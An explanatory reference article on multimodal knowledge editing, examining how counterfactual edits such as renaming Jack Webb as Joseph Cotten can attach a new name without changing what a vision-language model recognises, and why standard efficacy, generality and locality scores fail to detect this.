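# Shortcut overfitting in model editing: when an edit attaches a new name without changing what the model recognises in the image

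## How vision-language models name what they see, and how they are edited

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Given a photograph and the question "Who is the actor featured in this image?", it answers with a name. Model editing means changing one such answer without retraining the model or disturbing the rest of its knowledge. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark called EC-Bench. In one of its examples, the picture shows the actor Jack Webb, and the edit makes the model answer "Joseph Cotten", the name of a different actor. Researchers deliberately use counterfactual edits like this one because nothing else would lead the model to give the new answer, so its appearance shows where the edit has taken effect.

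After the edit, the model answers "Joseph Cotten" when shown the picture, as intended. But it may also answer "Joseph Cotten" when asked, in text alone, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" The edit concerned a photograph, so the answer to this question should not have changed. Wu and colleagues call this fault entity identity confusion, and they found it with nearly every editing method they tried. The fault doesn't show whether, inside the model, the photograph now leads to Joseph Cotten or still leads to Jack Webb, who has acquired a second name.

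### From image to name

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The projector maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents words. In LLaVA, a widely used open model, the projector is a small network; MiniGPT-4, another open model, has a larger module called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The language model receives the projected image vectors and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) as one sequence and processes both in the same way.

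The language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the version of LLaVA that EC-Bench uses, numbered 0 to 31. At every position in the sequence the model keeps a running vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on the position by itself. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

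$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position yields a probability for every possible next token. The model emits one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process, so "Jack Webb" comes out piece by piece.

This path has no labelled place that holds the identity of the man in the picture. Its stages do run in a fixed order, though, and a text-only question enters at the language model, skipping the two earlier stages, the vision encoder and the projector.

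Three terms describe what the model has to know to answer. An *entity* is the person, place, work or thing that an image shows or a name refers to; EC-Bench includes Jack Webb, County Tipperary and the film *The Full Monty*. An *image-entity binding* is the model's link from what an image shows to the entity the model identifies in it, for example from a photograph to Jack Webb. An *entity-entity relation* is a fact that links an entity to another entity or to an attribute, such as Jack Webb being best known for playing Joe Friday. A model can use a relation without any image.

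Many questions about pictures need both a binding and a relation. To say which role the man in the photograph is best known for, the model has to get from the image to Jack Webb and then from Jack Webb to Joe Friday. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write this as a join of two pieces of knowledge:

$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o).$$

The binding $(i, e)$ supplies the entity, which becomes the subject $s$ of a relation $r$ with object $o$. An error in either the binding or the fact $(s, r, o)$ can produce a wrong answer. A model that mistakes a picture of the footballer Alexis Mac Allister for one of Lionel Messi has *misrecognised* it. Zhang and colleagues call it a *misreading* error when the model recognises Messi but gets his club wrong.

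### What an edit is meant to change

Editing began as a way to repair factual errors in text-only models. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, changing its answer to "Windhoek". Facts also go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still name Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson had replaced her. Retraining a large model for each correction is far too expensive. In models that process images, an edit typically corrects the misrecognition of a picture.

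The formal task is short. A model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ receives an image $i$ and a question $x$ and gives the old answer $y$:

$$f(i, x; \theta) = y.$$

The editor looks for new parameters $\theta'$ such that

$$f(i, x; \theta') = y',$$

where $y'$ is the target answer, while the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs stays as it was. In the example $i$ is the photograph, $x$ asks who the actor is, $y$ is "Jack Webb" and $y'$ is "Joseph Cotten". Some methods leave $\theta$ alone and get the new answer by other means, but they aim at the same equation.

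Jack Webb is the old entity, $e$, and Joseph Cotten is the new entity, $e^*$. The editor also wants *rebinding*, a change from $(i, e)$ to $(i, e^*)$, so that the photograph leads the model to Cotten and the facts about him. When asked where the man in the picture died, the model should answer "Los Angeles", because Cotten died there. What the model knows about Webb should not change.

The equation that defines success contains only the answer, which is a string of text, and not $e$ or $e^*$. Any $\theta'$ that produces the string therefore satisfies it. Wu and colleagues trace the fault to this gap between what the editor wants and what the objective requires.

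### The editing methods

Pan, Fan and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, divide editing methods into those that store new knowledge in the model's parameters and those that supply it from outside.

The simplest way to change the parameters is *fine-tuning the language model*, or continuing ordinary training on the edit example alone. In EC-Bench, fine-tuning LLaVA takes ten training steps and changes only the feed-forward block of the last layer, layer 31. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the new answer doesn't carry over to related questions, and answers to unrelated questions change.

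*Fine-tuning the vision side* applies the same procedure to parts that come before the language model: the projector in LLaVA, the Q-Former in MiniGPT-4, and the last block of the image encoder in Qwen-VL. Such an edit cannot change the answers to text-only questions, which bypass those parts.

In KnowledgeEditor (*KE*), De Cao and colleagues train a second network to predict a change to the model's weights. Its inputs are the question, the old and new answers, and the fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights). The network is trained to make the edited model give the new answer to the question and its paraphrases, and to keep the model's predictions on other inputs close to the originals.

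*MEND*, from Mitchell and colleagues, also uses trained networks to propose the weight change, but these networks transform the gradient. For a single example, the gradient of a $d \times d$ weight matrix is the product of two vectors of length $d$, so the editing network can take $2d$ numbers as input instead of $d^2$. This makes the method practical for large models. In EC-Bench, both KE and MEND edit the feed-forward blocks of layers 29 to 31, so by default every method there that changes the language model's own weights does so in its final layers.

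*SERAC*, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), leaves the original model unchanged. It stores each edit in an external memory and trains a classifier to estimate whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the estimate is at least 0.5, a separate "counterfactual model" answers using the input and the most relevant edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

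*IKE*, introduced by Zheng, Li and colleagues in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), puts the edit in the prompt. The prompt gives the new fact and a set of worked examples before the user's question. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts these examples into three types: copying the new answer, updating the answer to a reworded version of the question, and retaining the old answer to a question outside the edit's scope. IKE has no counterpart to SERAC's classifier, so the new fact precedes every test question, relevant or not, and the model has to determine whether it applies.

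*ROME* and *MEMIT* belong to text-only editing. To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues blurred the subject's name with noise, then restored the model's internal states one at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. The feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, turned out to matter most. ROME treats one such block as a memory that maps a key (the subject) to a value (what the model recalls about it), and rewrites its weight matrix $W$ so that the subject's key $k_*$ retrieves a new value $v_*$:

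$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{T}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys already in use, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and the old matrix's output. One such edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT as ROME's successor, which edits thousands of facts at once. Neither method carries over directly to photographs, because both take the key from the subject's name, and a question like "Who is the actor featured in this image?" doesn't include one.

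KE, MEND and SERAC must be trained before they can make any edits, and Wu and colleagues trained them on 5,000 cases. Fine-tuning and IKE don't need this training, though IKE takes its worked examples from a training set.

### From text edits to image edits

Nearly all of these methods were designed for text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) applied several of them to models that take images in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, and built MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing such models. Its two tasks are answering questions about images and writing captions, and its edits come from items the model had handled badly. In one illustration, the model calls a barrier a ladder, and the edit corrects it. To check whether a correction extends to similar images, they generated new ones with Stable Diffusion.

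In BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, the editing method MEND produced the target answer 99.4% of the time when it changed the language module and 65.2% when it changed the vision module. The language module looks like the better place to edit by that measure, which doesn't test whether the model now sees the object differently.

In *VLKEB*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) objected that generated pictures can drift from the originals and that MMEdit never tests whether a model can use what an edit has taught it. Their benchmark uses real photographs from a knowledge graph, a database that links each picture to a named entity and each entity to facts. One of its 8,174 edits makes a model identify a picture of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. A model that has learned this edit should also answer that the man in the picture plays in Saudi Arabia, as Ronaldo does, and no longer in the United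 States. MMEdit could not support such questions because its items had no links to entities. EC-Bench takes 1,545 of the VLKEB edits and adds questions about the old entity.

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues described how an edit could pass these benchmarks and still be wrong. Suppose a model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister in a photograph and therefore answers that the man plays for Liverpool. An edit could teach it the falsehood that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. Because Messi does play for Inter Miami, the model's answer would then be correct and the edit would score as a success, even though the model would still mistake Messi for Mac Allister.

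### Shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under conditions those tests leave out. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples, including an image classifier that seemed to recognise cows but relied on the grass around them, and failed when the cow stood somewhere else. Another classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but was identifying which hospital each scan came from, helped by a metal token visible in the image, and combining that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. If cows and grass always appear together in the training data, neither that data nor test data from the same source can show whether a classifier relies on the grass. That requires images of cows elsewhere, such as on a beach.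 Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting in the narrow sense, in which a rule already fails on fresh data of the familiar kind. A shortcut still works on such data and fails only when the kind of data changes.

Edits can have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 500 edits to correct a model's judgement of whether a bird was a land bird or a water bird, then tested the model on other photographs of the same species. After fine-tuning, the model scored 85.2% overall, but its score ranged from 60.9% to 98.5% depending on the combination of bird type and background, even though only the bird determines the right answer.

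In the Jack Webb edit, the misleading cue may be the model's own internal representation of Webb rather than anything in the picture. If the model already recognises him, that representation is present alongside the photograph's visual features each time the edit trains the model. Tying the new name to either one can produce "Joseph Cotten" for the edited question, a reworded question and another photograph of Webb. A text-only question about Webb distinguishes the two because it evokes the model's representation of him without the photograph.

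## Four internal changes that give the same correct answer

Before the edit, the model gets from the photograph to a name in two steps. It recognises Jack Webb, and from Webb it gets to his name:

photograph → Webb → "Jack Webb"

Here an unquoted name refers to an entity as the model represents it, and a quoted name refers to a string of text. At least four changes would make the model answer "Joseph Cotten" instead.

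*Rebinding* alters the first step: photograph → Cotten → "Joseph Cotten". The same route leads on to Cotten's facts.

A *name link* changes only the second step, giving photograph → Webb → "Joseph Cotten". The model still recognises Webb but now wrongly associates him with another man's name.

With a *question trigger*, the model's answer doesn't depend on the picture. The model has learned to answer a certain kind of question, such as "Who is the actor …?", with "Joseph Cotten".

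An *isolated label* does depend on the picture, but the model produces it without identifying either man: visual features → "Joseph Cotten". The features might belong to Webb's face or to something incidental, such as the backdrop. Either way, the string isn't linked to any facts about Cotten.

Question triggers and isolated labels both have precedents. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025), the editing method MEND left 96% of BLIP-2's answers unchanged on the usual test with unrelated pictures, but only 4% when the test included no picture. This suggests that the question alone could trigger the edit. Wang and colleagues' bird edits gave different results on different backgrounds. When they masked the backgrounds, the score of LiveEdit, a method that adjusts the model's hidden states, rose from 83.8% to 92.4%, so the backgrounds had been influencing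 the edited answers.

Wu and colleagues describe a successful edit as a set of changes to a graph of the model's knowledge. The edit should erase the edge from the photograph to Webb, add one from the photograph to Cotten, and add none between Webb and Cotten. Rebinding meets all three conditions, while a name link meets none. Question triggers and isolated labels don't fit naturally in the graph, because both lead to Cotten's name without passing through any entity.

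### What each change predicts

The table below is this reference's own analysis, derived from the four definitions rather than from an experiment. The role question uses two facts from EC-Bench, that Webb is best known for playing Joe Friday and Cotten for playing Holly Martins. "As before" means that the edit does not change the answer.

| Input | Rebinding | Name link | Question trigger | Isolated label |
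|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited picture, "Who is the actor featured in this image?" | "Joseph Cotten" | "Joseph Cotten" | "Joseph Cotten" | "Joseph Cotten" |
| Another picture of Webb, same question | "Joseph Cotten" or "Jack Webb", depending on how far the edit should reach | "Joseph Cotten" | "Joseph Cotten" | "Joseph Cotten" if the picture shares the features, otherwise "Jack Webb" |
| Text only, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" | As before | "Joseph Cotten" | "Joseph Cotten" | As before |
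| Text only, "Who is the actor Lily Tomlin?" | As before | As before | "Joseph Cotten" | As before |
| Edited picture, "Which role is this man best known for?" | Holly Martins | Joe Friday | Joe Friday | Joe Friday, or a guess if the model no longer recognises Webb |
| "Who is the actor featured in this image?", with no image | As before | As before | "Joseph Cotten" | As before |

Efficacy is measured on the edited picture with the edited question, where all four changes give the same correct answer. A wrong answer to the text question about Webb points to either a name link or a question trigger, and asking about Lily Tomlin or leaving out the image separates those two. A right answer doesn't establish rebinding, because an isolated label also leaves that answer unchanged. Of the six inputs, only the role question cleanly separates an isolated label from rebinding.

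Some cells depend on assumptions. A trigger might respond only to the words "featured in this image". It would then show up when the image is missing, but not in either text question. A link might also connect Webb to Cotten himself, not just to his name. The picture would then produce the answer "Holly Martins", as it would under rebinding, but so would a text question about Webb's best-known role.

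The role question also works only if the model answers immediately. Suppose a model with a name link first writes "This is Joseph Cotten". That name is now part of its input, so the model can get from it to Holly Martins through text, even though it recognised Webb in the picture. Current chat models often write out intermediate steps. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited facts in the text model Qwen3.5-9B and asked it questions that needed the new fact and one more. Of its correct answers, 81.3% went through the first fact and then the second. EC-Bench prevents such intermediate steps in its role question by offering Joe Friday as A and Holly Martins as B and telling the model to reply with one letter.

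A single edit can also combine these changes. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, and any adjustment that raises the probability of "Joseph Cotten" lowers the training loss, whether it acts through the picture's features, the representation of Webb or the wording of the question. Benchmark scores make the changes even harder to tell apart because they average over edits. If a group of edited models answers 60% of text questions about the old entity with the new name, 60% of the edits might have produced a strong name link, or nearly all of them might have produced a weak one.

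The two text-only rows apply only to edits that change who a picture shows. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) deals with a fault that looks like the reverse: after an edit, the model gives the updated answer when it receives the picture and question together, but the outdated one when it receives the question as text alone. If the edit was meant to correct a fact about Webb, such as where he died, the text answer should change along with the picture answer, whereas in the Cotten edit it should stay the same. Either a changed or an unchanged text answer can therefore be a fault, and scoring it requires knowing which piece of knowledge the editor meant to alter.

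### Why training does not settle which change occurs

The training objective depends only on the output string, so all four changes satisfy it. This is underdetermination, where several solutions fit the data equally well.

A small experiment shows that language models with the same test loss can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe these strings. The counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule, and checked whether it would still make the counts match. No training string begins that way, so the training data doesn't determine how the model should continue. After ordinary training, the model matched the counts 43.7% of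 the time. Two further models, one given extra helpful examples and the other misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these openings.

Ye and colleagues apply this argument to editing. Let $p$ be the distribution of text that the edit specifies and $P_{\theta'}$ the edited model's distribution. Training reduces the mismatch between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

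$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, P_{\theta'}] = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{P_{\theta'}(x)}.$$

The factor $p(x)$ weights every term. A question missing from the edit data has $p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so the model can answer it in any way without affecting the fit. Ye and colleagues had text edits in mind, but the formula does not depend on the kind of input. The Webb edit's data consist only of the photograph, the question and "Joseph Cotten", so "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" has weight zero.

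Something else must then select the solution, and Ye and colleagues identify it as inductive bias in a broad sense, covering the model's state before the edit, the weights that the method may change, and the details of the optimisation. In their text experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all produced the target answer at least 99% of the time, but their errors on other questions differed widely. When the researchers kept the subject and changed the relation, for example by asking when Microsoft was founded after an edit that made Steve Jobs its founder, the models wrongly favoured the edit's target in 26% of cases after MEND, 57% after ROME, 73% after MEMIT and 88% after fine-tuning. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, as in "Who is the founder of Amazon?", the rates were 16% for ROME, 18% for MEMIT, 60% for MEND and 92% for fine-tuning. Errors of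 the Amazon kind are the textual counterpart of a question trigger, while errors of the Microsoft kind resemble a name link, because the subject alone brings out the new answer.

Even the learning rate, which is not usually regarded as part of the method, can affect how much an edit overfits. MEMIT normally uses a rate of 0.5 when it searches for the subject's new internal representation. Ye and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, which satisfied the edit equally well, and the resulting models overfitted less. These models did better on every measure than those edited with MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT with constraints designed to prevent overfitting.

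Image edits show a similar spread. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos et al., 2026) tests two methods that store edits in separate memories, GRACE and WISE, on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. GRACE and the version of WISE that learns from text examples when to apply an edit both gave the target name for the edited picture at least 99% of the time. For another picture of the same thing, GRACE gave it 4.6% of the time and that version of WISE 98.1%. GRACE applies an edit only when the model's internal activations closely match the stored ones, so the new name rarely carries over to other photographs.

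The argument shows that the objective permits a name link, but only experiments can show whether one forms. The editing method also limits which changes are possible. Fine-tuning the projector alone leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it cannot create an association there between Webb and Cotten's name. An editor can also shrink the set of solutions by adding examples, such as the text question about Webb with its original answer. Ye and colleagues regard this as a real remedy, but one that takes a lot of data and training because each example constrains only the inputs it covers, and model editing is meant to avoid those demands.

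Hase, Hofweber and colleagues raise a similar doubt on philosophical grounds in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They treat editing as belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs on learning something new. They argue that a few training steps that make one string more probable look much like ordinary next-word prediction, and that neither pretraining nor later fine-tuning on fixed data teaches a model to revise its beliefs. The model may therefore have no existing mechanism for revising beliefs that an edit could engage. In that case, there is no reason to expect a model edited to give Cotten's name to give the facts about him as well.

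A stricter definition of success would help only if it covered the right inputs. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) calls an edit robust if the model gives the target answer for every equivalent pair of picture and question, and its answers to all other pairs stay the same. A name link can meet this standard because every input in the definition includes a picture, which excludes the text-only question about Webb. Taken literally, the definition even favours the name link over rebinding. The role question about the photograph is not equivalent to the edited question, so its answer should stay "Joe Friday", as it does under a name link. Rebinding changes the answer to "Holly Martins", which would count as damage.

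Zhang and colleagues avoid this by making the dependence explicit. Their *consistency* requirement is that a change in the binding must carry over to facts about the picture. If an edit changes $(i, e)$ to $(i, e^*)$, and the new entity has a fact $(e^*, r, o^*)$, then a question about $r$ for the same picture must get the answer $o^*$. For example, if the photograph is now bound to Cotten, the answer to a question about the role must change to Holly Martins. This condition rules out a name link and an isolated label, at least when the model answers directly.

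### Is rebinding well defined when the edit is false?

So far we have treated rebinding as the ideal, but we have left open the table entry for what the model should say about another picture of Webb. That entry is hard to fill in because the edit is counterfactual. The model recognised Webb correctly, and the edit trains it to be wrong. An editor could intend at least three things by such an edit.

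On the narrowest reading, this one photograph shows Cotten. That is coherent, since people mislabel photographs and some actors look alike. Other pictures of Webb still show Webb, and nothing about either man changes. On a wider reading, everyone with this face is Cotten, so all of Webb's pictures show Cotten too. On the third reading, the man in the picture is still Webb but now goes by the name "Joseph Cotten". He keeps his role as Joe Friday, and "Joseph Cotten" could be a correct answer to a text question about who Jack Webb is. A name link would therefore be the correct way to carry out a renaming request.

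The training example is identical in all three cases. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context, because an edit contains only an input and an output, without the source or surrounding conversation that a person would use to interpret it. Only the benchmark's designers rule out renaming, which Huang and colleagues do in VLKEB by testing for Ronaldo's facts after their Messi edit. A name link therefore fails by the benchmark's aims, though the edited model never received those aims.

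Passing the image generality test then rules out the narrowest reading. Huang and colleagues test the model on a second photograph of the old entity, taken from a different angle or with a different appearance, and count the new name as correct. To pass, the model has to misname pictures of Webb in general without changing its answers for pictures of other people. It needs something that Webb's pictures share and other pictures lack, and a model that recognises Webb already has this in its representation of him. Attaching the new name there produces the required answer for every picture in which the model recognises Webb, so a name link would lead to a perfect image generality score. Such a score does not prove that the edit created a name link, because the vision encoder might group pictures of the same face before the model identifies anyone, and an edit could in principle redirect that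 whole group to Cotten.

Even if it did, the wider reading would leave some cases unresolved. Nikandrou and colleagues give the example of the nadaswaram, a wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell. Suppose an edit makes the model call pictures of nadaswarams "oboe". It is then unclear what the model should call a picture of a real oboe. "Oboe" would give two different-looking instruments the same name, while "nadaswaram" would swap their names, which nobody requested. The edit provides no grounds for either answer, and Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that the expected answer is undefined. The same problem arises with real photographs of Joseph Cotten. VLKEB's locality test doesn't resolve it, because the test uses pictures of entities outside the edits.

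False edits often have this effect. Hase and colleagues give the example of supposing that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and there is no accepted method for deciding which of these the model should adopt. The problem can be worse with pictures, because the picture may show the feature that defines the entity. One EC-Bench edit makes the model identify the Belgian flag as Japan's, and the benchmark then expects "Tokyo" when the model is asked for that country's capital. An actor could have had a different face, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for the black, yellow and red flag to be Japan's, or what the white flag with the red disc would then be.

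Pictures that plainly contradict the edit are common in VLKEB. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen for them and found 1,070 among the 2,693 cases left after cleaning, about 40%. Either the picture contains the old entity's name, as when a poster reads "Apollo 13" and the target is "Primary Colors", or it shows the wrong kind of thing, such as a cartoon when the target is a real person. In one case, the picture shows the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and the edit calls it Brasenose College, Oxford. A model that writes out its reasoning identified the library, noted the conflict and rejected the edit. With IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt, the reasoning model Vision-R1 saw another picture of the same entity. It gave the new answer and based it on the edit in 57.2% of ordinary cases but only 10.8% of contradictory ones. The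 scoring counts each refusal as a failure, though a person given the same picture and claim would probably refuse too.

Rebinding is therefore only partly defined for a counterfactual edit. It determines the answers for the edited picture, for facts about the person in it and for text questions about either man's identity, whether the edit covers one photograph or all of Webb's. Tests that use those inputs are still meaningful if renaming is ruled out. There is no agreed answer for Webb's other pictures until someone decides how far the edit should reach, and there is none for Cotten's real pictures.

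Correcting a real mistake removes the ambiguity, because every question then has a true answer. Suppose the model identified a photograph of Jack Webb as "Joseph Cotten", and an edit taught it to answer "Jack Webb". The correct names for other pictures of both men, and the facts about them, don't change. The old entity is Cotten, whom the model wrongly recognised, so a name link would run photograph → Cotten → "Jack Webb". The model would then misname photographs of Cotten, and a test with those photographs would expose the link. In the counterfactual edit, the matching test uses other pictures of Webb, and the benchmark counts the name link's answer as correct.

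Nikandrou and colleagues therefore edit only pictures that a model has failed to recognise. In such cases the wrong answer may be little more than a guess, with no firmly recognised old entity for a name link to start from. An isolated label is then the more likely alternative to rebinding, and they did find that models given a corrected name rarely produced the facts that go with it. A practical drawback is that each model makes different mistakes and so needs its own set of edits. The three models they tested needed 871, 864 and 796. Hase and colleagues add that errors become harder to collect as models improve, because the remaining errors occur only on difficult questions.

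Counterfactual edits, by contrast, work for any model that knows the entities. The experimenter knows in advance which old entity to look for and can choose facts on which the two entities differ, so these edits are well suited to tracing which path an edit has changed. They are a poorer guide to how well a method would repair a real error because, as Hase and colleagues point out, earlier work found it easier to insert falsehoods into a model than to correct its mistakes.

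## Why efficacy, generality and locality scores miss the fault

Benchmarks for image edits usually report five scores: one for whether the edit worked, two for whether it carries over to similar inputs, and two for whether it leaves unrelated answers alone. An edit that attaches a new name without changing what the model recognises in the image can still get full marks on all five.

### The five scores

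*Efficacy*, which some benchmarks call reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the target answer to the edited question about the edited picture. Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over the benchmark's edits. Then

$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i, x; \theta') = y'].$$

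*Text generality* replaces the question $x$ with a rewording $x_r$. For the Webb edit, the rewording is "Which actor is shown in this picture?" *Image generality* keeps the question and replaces the picture $i$ with another picture $i_r$ of the same entity:

$$\text{T-Gen} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i, x_r; \theta') = y'], \qquad \text{I-Gen} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i_r, x; \theta') = y'].$$

Locality has no target answer. It compares the model's answers before and after the edit, either to an unrelated text question $x_l$ or to an unrelated picture and question $(i_l, x_l)$:

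$$\text{T-Loc} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_l; \theta') = f(x_l; \theta)], \qquad \text{I-Loc} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(i_l, x_l; \theta') = f(i_l, x_l; \theta)].$$

The definitions vary slightly between benchmarks. In Cheng and colleagues' formulas for MMEdit, generality compares the edited model's answer to a variant with its own answer to the edited question, not with the target. Taken literally, this gives a perfect score to a model that the edit didn't change, as long as its answers are consistent. VLKEB and EC-Bench compare the answer to the variant with the target.

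The next table shows which of the four internal changes would pass each score. The entries follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

| Score | Rebinding | Name link | Question trigger | Isolated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Text generality | Pass | Pass | Pass if the trigger covers the rewording | Pass |
| Image generality | Pass if the rebinding extends to other pictures of Webb | Pass | Pass | Pass if the other picture shares the features |
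| Text locality | Pass | Pass | Pass unless the trigger is very broad | Pass |
| Image locality | Pass | Pass | Fail if the question resembles the edited one | Pass unless the picture shares the features |

Only the name link passes every row without a condition, and image generality even favours it over a rebinding that covers a single photograph.

### Why locality questions do not catch a name link

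A name link changes the model's answers only on pictures of Webb, where the benchmarks count the new name as correct anyway, and on text questions about him. The benchmarks could include these text questions in their locality tests, but their locality questions come from elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues tested text locality with Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, because they wanted to protect what the language model had learned before it was connected to a vision encoder. VLKEB used the same collection. Such questions can reveal broad damage, but one of them would mention Jack Webb only by chance.

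MMEdit's image locality test uses pictures and questions from OK-VQA, a general set of questions about images. *BalancEdit* (2025) describes this as a random sample that makes the evaluation easier, and *ComprehendEdit* (2024) describes conventional locality samples as "significantly different from the edited samples". In VLKEB, Huang and colleagues made the test harder by choosing pictures that resemble the edited ones but show entities outside the edits.

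EC-Bench reuses these pictures, and some are much closer to the edit than others. The locality picture for the Webb edit represents the University of Florida, and the question asks which educational institution it is. For an edit that renames a scene from *The Full Monty*, the locality picture comes from *The Ladykillers*, and the question again asks for the film's title. This second pair could expose a question trigger, because the wording is nearly the same but the film is different. Neither pair could expose a name link. Even a photograph of an actor who looked like Webb would not expose one, because the model would identify that other actor, whose name the edit had not touched. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* has stricter locality tests with inputs that resemble the edit, but these are designed to catch edits that ignore the picture.

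Wu and colleagues' results show how badly image locality can mislead. On LLaVA, MEND has the highest image locality of the six methods (86.8%), while fine-tuning the projector scores only 18.8%. Yet MEND is one of the worst methods for entity identity confusion. When asked a text question about the old entity, the model edited with MEND wrongly gives the new entity's name 97.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% after projector fine-tuning, the same rate as the unedited model.

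Locality scores can also be insensitive to the damage they are meant to measure. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited the text model Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and varied the strength of its constraint on other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. As the constraint weakened, the share of unrelated questions for which the model's most probable next token stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. A common locality score, which only checks whether the model still prefers the old answer to the edit's new one, fell from 89.7% to 87.1%. EC-Bench avoids this weakness by comparing answers before and after the edit, but it can still miss damage that its questions don't cover.

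### Partial credit for a wrong answer

The formulas above count a whole answer as right or wrong. In practice, EC-Bench gives credit for each token. Suppose the target answer has $L$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_L$. At position $t$, the evaluator gives the model the picture, the question and the *correct* tokens up to that point, written $y_{<t}$, and takes the most probable next token:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_w \, p(w \mid i, x, y_{<t}).$$

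The score for the edit is the share of positions where this matches the target:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t].$$

This is *teacher-forced token accuracy*. Teacher forcing means that the evaluator replaces each wrong token with the right one before the model predicts the next.

The unedited model recognises Jack Webb in the photograph. Suppose it splits "Joseph Cotten" into four tokens: "Joseph", "C", "ott" and "en". This split and the predictions below are illustrative.

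| Position | Part of the name supplied | Model's prediction | Correct token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | "Jack" | "Joseph" | 0 |
| 2 | "Joseph" | "Gord" | "C" | 0 |
| 3 | "Joseph C" | "ott" | "ott" | 1 |
| 4 | "Joseph Cott" | "en" | "en" | 1 |

The model scores 50%, although it would have answered "Jack Webb" if it had generated the whole name on its own. The last two predictions show only that it can complete a famous name, which it could do without a picture.

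This explains why unedited models score well above zero for efficacy in EC-Bench: 25.4% for Qwen-VL, 29.4% for MiniGPT-4, 32.4% for LLaVA and 32.8% for mPLUG-Owl2. The targets are deliberately false, so very little of this can come from models already giving the target answer. Some tokens are correct even without help from the evaluator. When an edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford, for example, the target starts with the same word as the old answer. Such overlaps are likely because VLKEB pairs entities of the same kind.

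The scale therefore starts at around 30%, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of edits succeeded. The text question about the old entity uses the same scoring, which is why unedited LLaVA already scores 26.1% on it.

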